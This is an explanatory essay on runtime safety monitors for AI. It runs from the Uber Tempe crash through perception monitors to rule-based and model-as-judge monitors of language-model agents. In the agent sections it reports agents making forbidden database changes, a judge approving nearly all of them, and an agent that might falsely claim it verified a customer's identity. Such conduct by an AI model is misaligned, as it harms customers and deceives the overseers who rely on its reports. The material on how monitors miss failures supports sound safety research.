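On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. According to the NTSB investigation, the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
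|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately travelling along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
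| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Suppose the car had also carried a fault-free monitor that used the same local model and braked whenever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. This rule is sensible, but the monitor would have found nothing wrong until 1.5 seconds before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how abruptly it could begin, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop and had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. The sensors had detected something in time, but the monitor would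 have braked too late because the local model was wrong.

A precaution against false alarms made matters worse. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to nonexistent dangers. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of the impact.

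This left the operator as the real monitor. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

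The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking rule more than the perception.

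After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and stopped discarding the record of an object's movement. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That claim concerns one scene that the engineers had studied closely, so it gives little evidence about scenes they had not thought of.

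### Simple braking or better perception

Conventional emergency braking uses radar or lidar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short program brakes if the gap is closing too fast. It does this without identifying the obstacle as, for example, a person or a bicycle. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that such a layer can often make a car safe enough even if its AI has not been assured. To keep a car in its lane, they suggest a cable under the road whose signal the car could detect and follow. Changing the road in this way makes perception easy, but it is more realistic for a fixed bus route than for every street in a city.

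Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident that simple braking is enough. They cite American data that sort human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Some of these systems also use machine learning to interpret sensor data, so even they may not be assured.

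Sudden braking can be dangerous too. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Better perception could detect more hazards, and do so earlier, so the car could respond more gently, but nobody knows how to assure its accuracy.

Their compromise is to put a learned safety system between the AI and the backup. In the example, this system would also treat the box as an unknown obstruction, but early enough to change lanes. The backup would then rarely have to act, so an abrupt response would be more tolerable. Nuclear plants use similar layers. A limitation system is meant to keep the reactor within safe limits so that the disruptive shutdown system is seldom needed.

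Designers could also fit several simple backups. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras with conventional software could look further ahead on a motorway and reduce the car's speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, but the component would also need assurance, because a wrong choice could disable the protection.

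### How well monitors of perception perform

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* measures the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains and the performance lost, and shows that the choice of evaluation can change how good a monitor appears. It requires engineers to state their safety assumptions so that they can check whether the evaluation matches the requirements of the whole system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, recommends that an evaluation also cover the monitor's running time and hardware needs. It notes that researchers often test a detection method separately from the machine that will use it.

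*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adapts the three measures to camera-assisted aircraft landing. The safety gain is the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, the residual hazard is the share it accepts, and the availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects. The first two measures mean little without the third, because a monitor that rejected every image would score perfectly on both.

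*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports one of the better results, for a monitor of a neural network used in driving. In difficult scenarios, the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios meant to represent normal driving.

These samples are small. The study calculates with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor raises a false alarm in no more than 3.6 per cent of normal scenarios, or about one in 28. The same kind of calculation for the two missed failures gives an upper limit of about 21 per cent on the share of failures missed. An assessor cannot convert either figure into a rate per hour without knowing how often such scenarios occur on real roads.

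*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests a method that corrects perception errors while a car is driving. The study used 54 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. With perfect information about its surroundings, the car completed all 54 safely, so its control software was adequate. With learned perception, it completed 9 safely, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. With the correction, it completed 33 of those 45 safely.

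The method comes with a theorem that guarantees safety if the perception errors stay within limits estimated from data. The errors exceeded these limits in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, so the guarantee did not apply there, even if the theorem is correct. Similarly, a proof about the drone's monitor does not protect against a false position.

Objects that the perception software misses completely are particularly hard for a monitor to catch. Many networks report a confidence score with each detection, and a monitor could treat low scores as a warning, but *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may produce no detection and therefore no score. Its monitor instead looks for unusual activity inside a network that processes lidar data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector has missed a person by comparing the detector's internal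 signals with those of a separate, general-purpose AI model. This can reveal failures in which the detector's own signals look normal, but the monitor then depends on a second large network that nobody can fully inspect.

### Fixed rules for software agents

Some AI systems act only through software. An *agent* built on a language model might answer an airline's customers and cancel their bookings by sending commands to a database. Each command has a name and details, such as a booking number, so a monitor can read exactly what the agent is about to do without a machine-learning model to interpret it.

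*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about the actions of agents that use language models. A rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. For example, before an agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prearranged action or make the language model reconsider.

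Wang and colleagues first tested rules on an agent that writes and runs programs, using 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. For two of these kinds, the agent's programs did not contain the mistake that the instructions asked for. For the rest, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run, or 91 per cent. They then inspected the flagged programs and found that 58 of them, or 17 per cent, were harmless.

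The second test gave a household robot hazardous instructions in ten categories. The robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. The rules also prevented violations in all eight scenarios in which a self-driving car had broken a traffic law or failed to complete its journey.

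These results show that the language can express useful rules and that simple checks can enforce them within milliseconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results do not show how well the rules would work against unforeseen hazards.

When OpenAI's language model o1 wrote the rules instead, they stopped 87 per cent of risky programs that were not among its examples, and they worked in five of the eight driving scenarios. According to the paper's summary, the rules for the household robot caught 71 per cent of the hazards, and 96 per cent of their interventions were justified, but a table in the same paper gives 96 per cent as the share of hazards caught.

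Later systems base their rules on more trustworthy facts. *NOMOS* (2026) translates a company's written policy into rules that check each proposed command. The rules use only facts from the customer's messages and the actual results of earlier commands, never the agent's own claims. An agent therefore cannot satisfy a rule that requires identity verification by wrongly stating that it has verified the customer.

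The check in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) always gives the same verdict for the same command and the same stored facts. On 2,975 commands from recorded runs, it gave the same verdicts when it examined the finished run as in a simulation where it checked each command before the command took effect. Engineers can therefore test such a check on old records and expect the same verdicts in use.

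Blocking commands can even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a wrong change to a database would have made the task impossible, so blocking the change improved both safety and success.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a fixed rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and that tests do not show that a set of rules covers every tool or procedure. Rules can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier finding that formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but also raised alarms in 29.3 per cent of harmless ones.

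A fixed rule is possible if the proposed action is explicit and a reliable record contains every fact that the requirement mentions.

| Requirement for an agent | What a fixed rule could check |
|---|---|
| Make no payment above £500 without approval | The amount and the record of approvals |
| Cancel a booking only within 24 hours of purchase | The time of purchase and the current time |
| Open only approved websites | The address and the list of approved sites |
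| Delete no files outside one folder | The location of each file, at the moment of deletion |
| Do not mislead a customer | No adequate rule, because this depends on meaning |
| Write no insecure programs | Rules for some known mistakes only |

Where the rule is enforced also matters. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting deletions by searching a program's text for a particular command. But a program can delete a file in many other ways, or build the command only as it runs. A check in the operating system, which has to carry out every deletion, would be much harder to avoid.

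### A second model as judge

Where no fixed rule exists, a second language model can read a record of the agent's behaviour and judge whether it was acceptable. Im (2026) tested this method in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and agents for an airline and a shop. For each conversation, the benchmark included the correct final state of the database, which Im could compare with the judge's verdict.

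When the judge examined the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 per cent of the conversations. Running a judge again therefore does not show whether its verdicts are correct, because it can repeat the same errors.

Two people also independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The judge approved 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, even when Im gave it the policy or the full conversation. One of these conversations had ended politely, with nothing in its tone to suggest a mistake. A stronger model approved 6 of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

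A simple rule that used no model caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did. The rule relied on the benchmark's answers to determine whether the database should have changed. A real airline doesn't have those answers, so it couldn't install the rule as a monitor. The comparison still shows how much a judge can miss, but 11 cases are too few to give precise error rates.

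Im also tested three safeguards that operated during the conversation. One checked the evidence before a change, one asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and one stopped the conversation and handed it to a person. Without them, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of conversations, and the safeguards did not reduce this share significantly. In the conversations he traced, the safeguards, like Uber's car, worked from inaccurate information. They read a summary of the evidence that left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests.

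Using a model to judge every action also adds delay. For comparison, *NOMOS* rebuilt a design in which a language model must approve each change to the database. The airline simulations took 74 per cent longer on average with this design, whereas a fixed rule takes only microseconds.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a system whose main function needs AI will often need AI to check it. They want such checkers to differ from the system they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. The judge in Im's study approved nearly all forbidden changes, so it would fail the second condition for those changes.

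### What remains of the product result

If an assessor cannot credibly claim that a monitor might be fault-free, as with the monitor in the simulated car, they cannot use the product result to take credit for the monitor. They can rely on the monitor's measured coverage instead, but this takes far more testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby convert a target of one death per billion miles into roughly $10^{-7}$ per hour. If a monitor had one chance in 1,000 of containing a fault, the car alone could fail $10^{-4}$ times per hour and still meet the target. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it takes about 10,000 failure-free hours to support that rate. If the monitor missed 2 failures in 31, the car could fail only about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ times per hour, which would take about 650,000 hours to support. If it missed 21 per cent, it would take about two million hours.

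Separating the monitor's rule from its perception can recover part of the result. If errors in the monitor's local model conceal a share $w$ of violations, they affect the bound as failures of shared equipment do. The bound is then $f_A\,[w + (1-w)\,p_B]$, where $p_B$ is now the probability that the rule contains a fault.

In the CARLA experiment, perception errors made the correction fail in 12 of 45 unsafe scenarios. If $w$ were also 12/45 for a monitor and $p_B$ were $10^{-3}$, proving the rule perfect would lower the bound by less than 0.3 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from perception.

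A learned monitor is more useful if it works in front of a conventional backup. The assessor can treat the AI and its learned monitor as one operational system and measure how often it needs the backup. Suppose a car's AI alone would need the backup once in 1,000 hours, and a learned monitor prevents nine out of ten of these emergencies. The combined system then needs the backup $10^{-4}$ times per hour. If the backup has one chance in 1,000 of containing a fault, the bound is $10^{-7}$ per hour, as it was for the drone.

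Nobody has to show that the learned monitor is fault-free or independent of the AI, because testing the two together counts the errors they share. But the bound covers only the dangers that the backup can detect and prevent. If simple braking cannot prevent sideways collisions, those collisions need a separate estimate.

The product can also apply to fixed rules for software agents. If a rule covered every forbidden change in Im's conversations and had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the bound on missed forbidden changes would be 0.11 per cent of conversations instead of 11.1 per cent. This assumes that neither training nor an attacker directs the agent towards the rule's faults.

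### Assuring the AI itself

Some researchers think that the safety case should also contain evidence about the AI component. Winther and Fredriksen describe one method for collecting it, AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2021. Developers repeat its six stages as they build a machine-learning component, gathering evidence about the component's safety and organising it with standard patterns of argument.

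The product result is a reason to do this even with a good monitor, because lowering $f_A$ lowers the bound in proportion. Better AI also makes the backup intervene less often and may prevent accidents that no monitor checks for. A car whose monitor must itself recognise pedestrians cannot be assessed without evidence about a learned component. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches.

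Winther and Fredriksen object that making the AI itself safe can waste much of its value. Developers might have to choose a simpler kind of AI, restrict what it learns, or reject any output that a conventional program does not recognise as safe, even if the output is better than the program's own. They prefer a monitor that watches the machine's state and intervenes only when danger is near. An unexpected action by the AI then causes an unnecessary stop rather than an accident, so it becomes a reliability problem, which usually requires much less evidence.

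They add that the AI can keep learning in use, because a separate safety function does not depend on how the AI works. This is reasonable if the safety function is conventional and covers every danger. If the safety function relies on learned perception, it could miss a larger share of the failures that remain after the AI is trained further.

In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intractable to make opaque AI reliably behave as intended. They ask regulators to require external monitoring and other protective designs, especially for high-risk uses. They argue that training a language model to suppress harmful answers will always be imperfect, because the model has a huge number of defects that each appear only rarely.

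Existing standards give some support to both approaches. ASTM's F3269-21 allows designers to meet safety requirements for a complex function, such as an AI, by monitoring it in operation instead of assuring it in advance. Winther and Fredriksen also mention ISO/IEC 5469, from 2024, as emerging guidance on AI and safety.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in a safety case still hold in service. For example, a safety case might claim that a car stays at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or broken. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong. The indicators can reveal a weak learned monitor before it contributes to an accident, provided the measured distances do not come from the same faulty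 perception.
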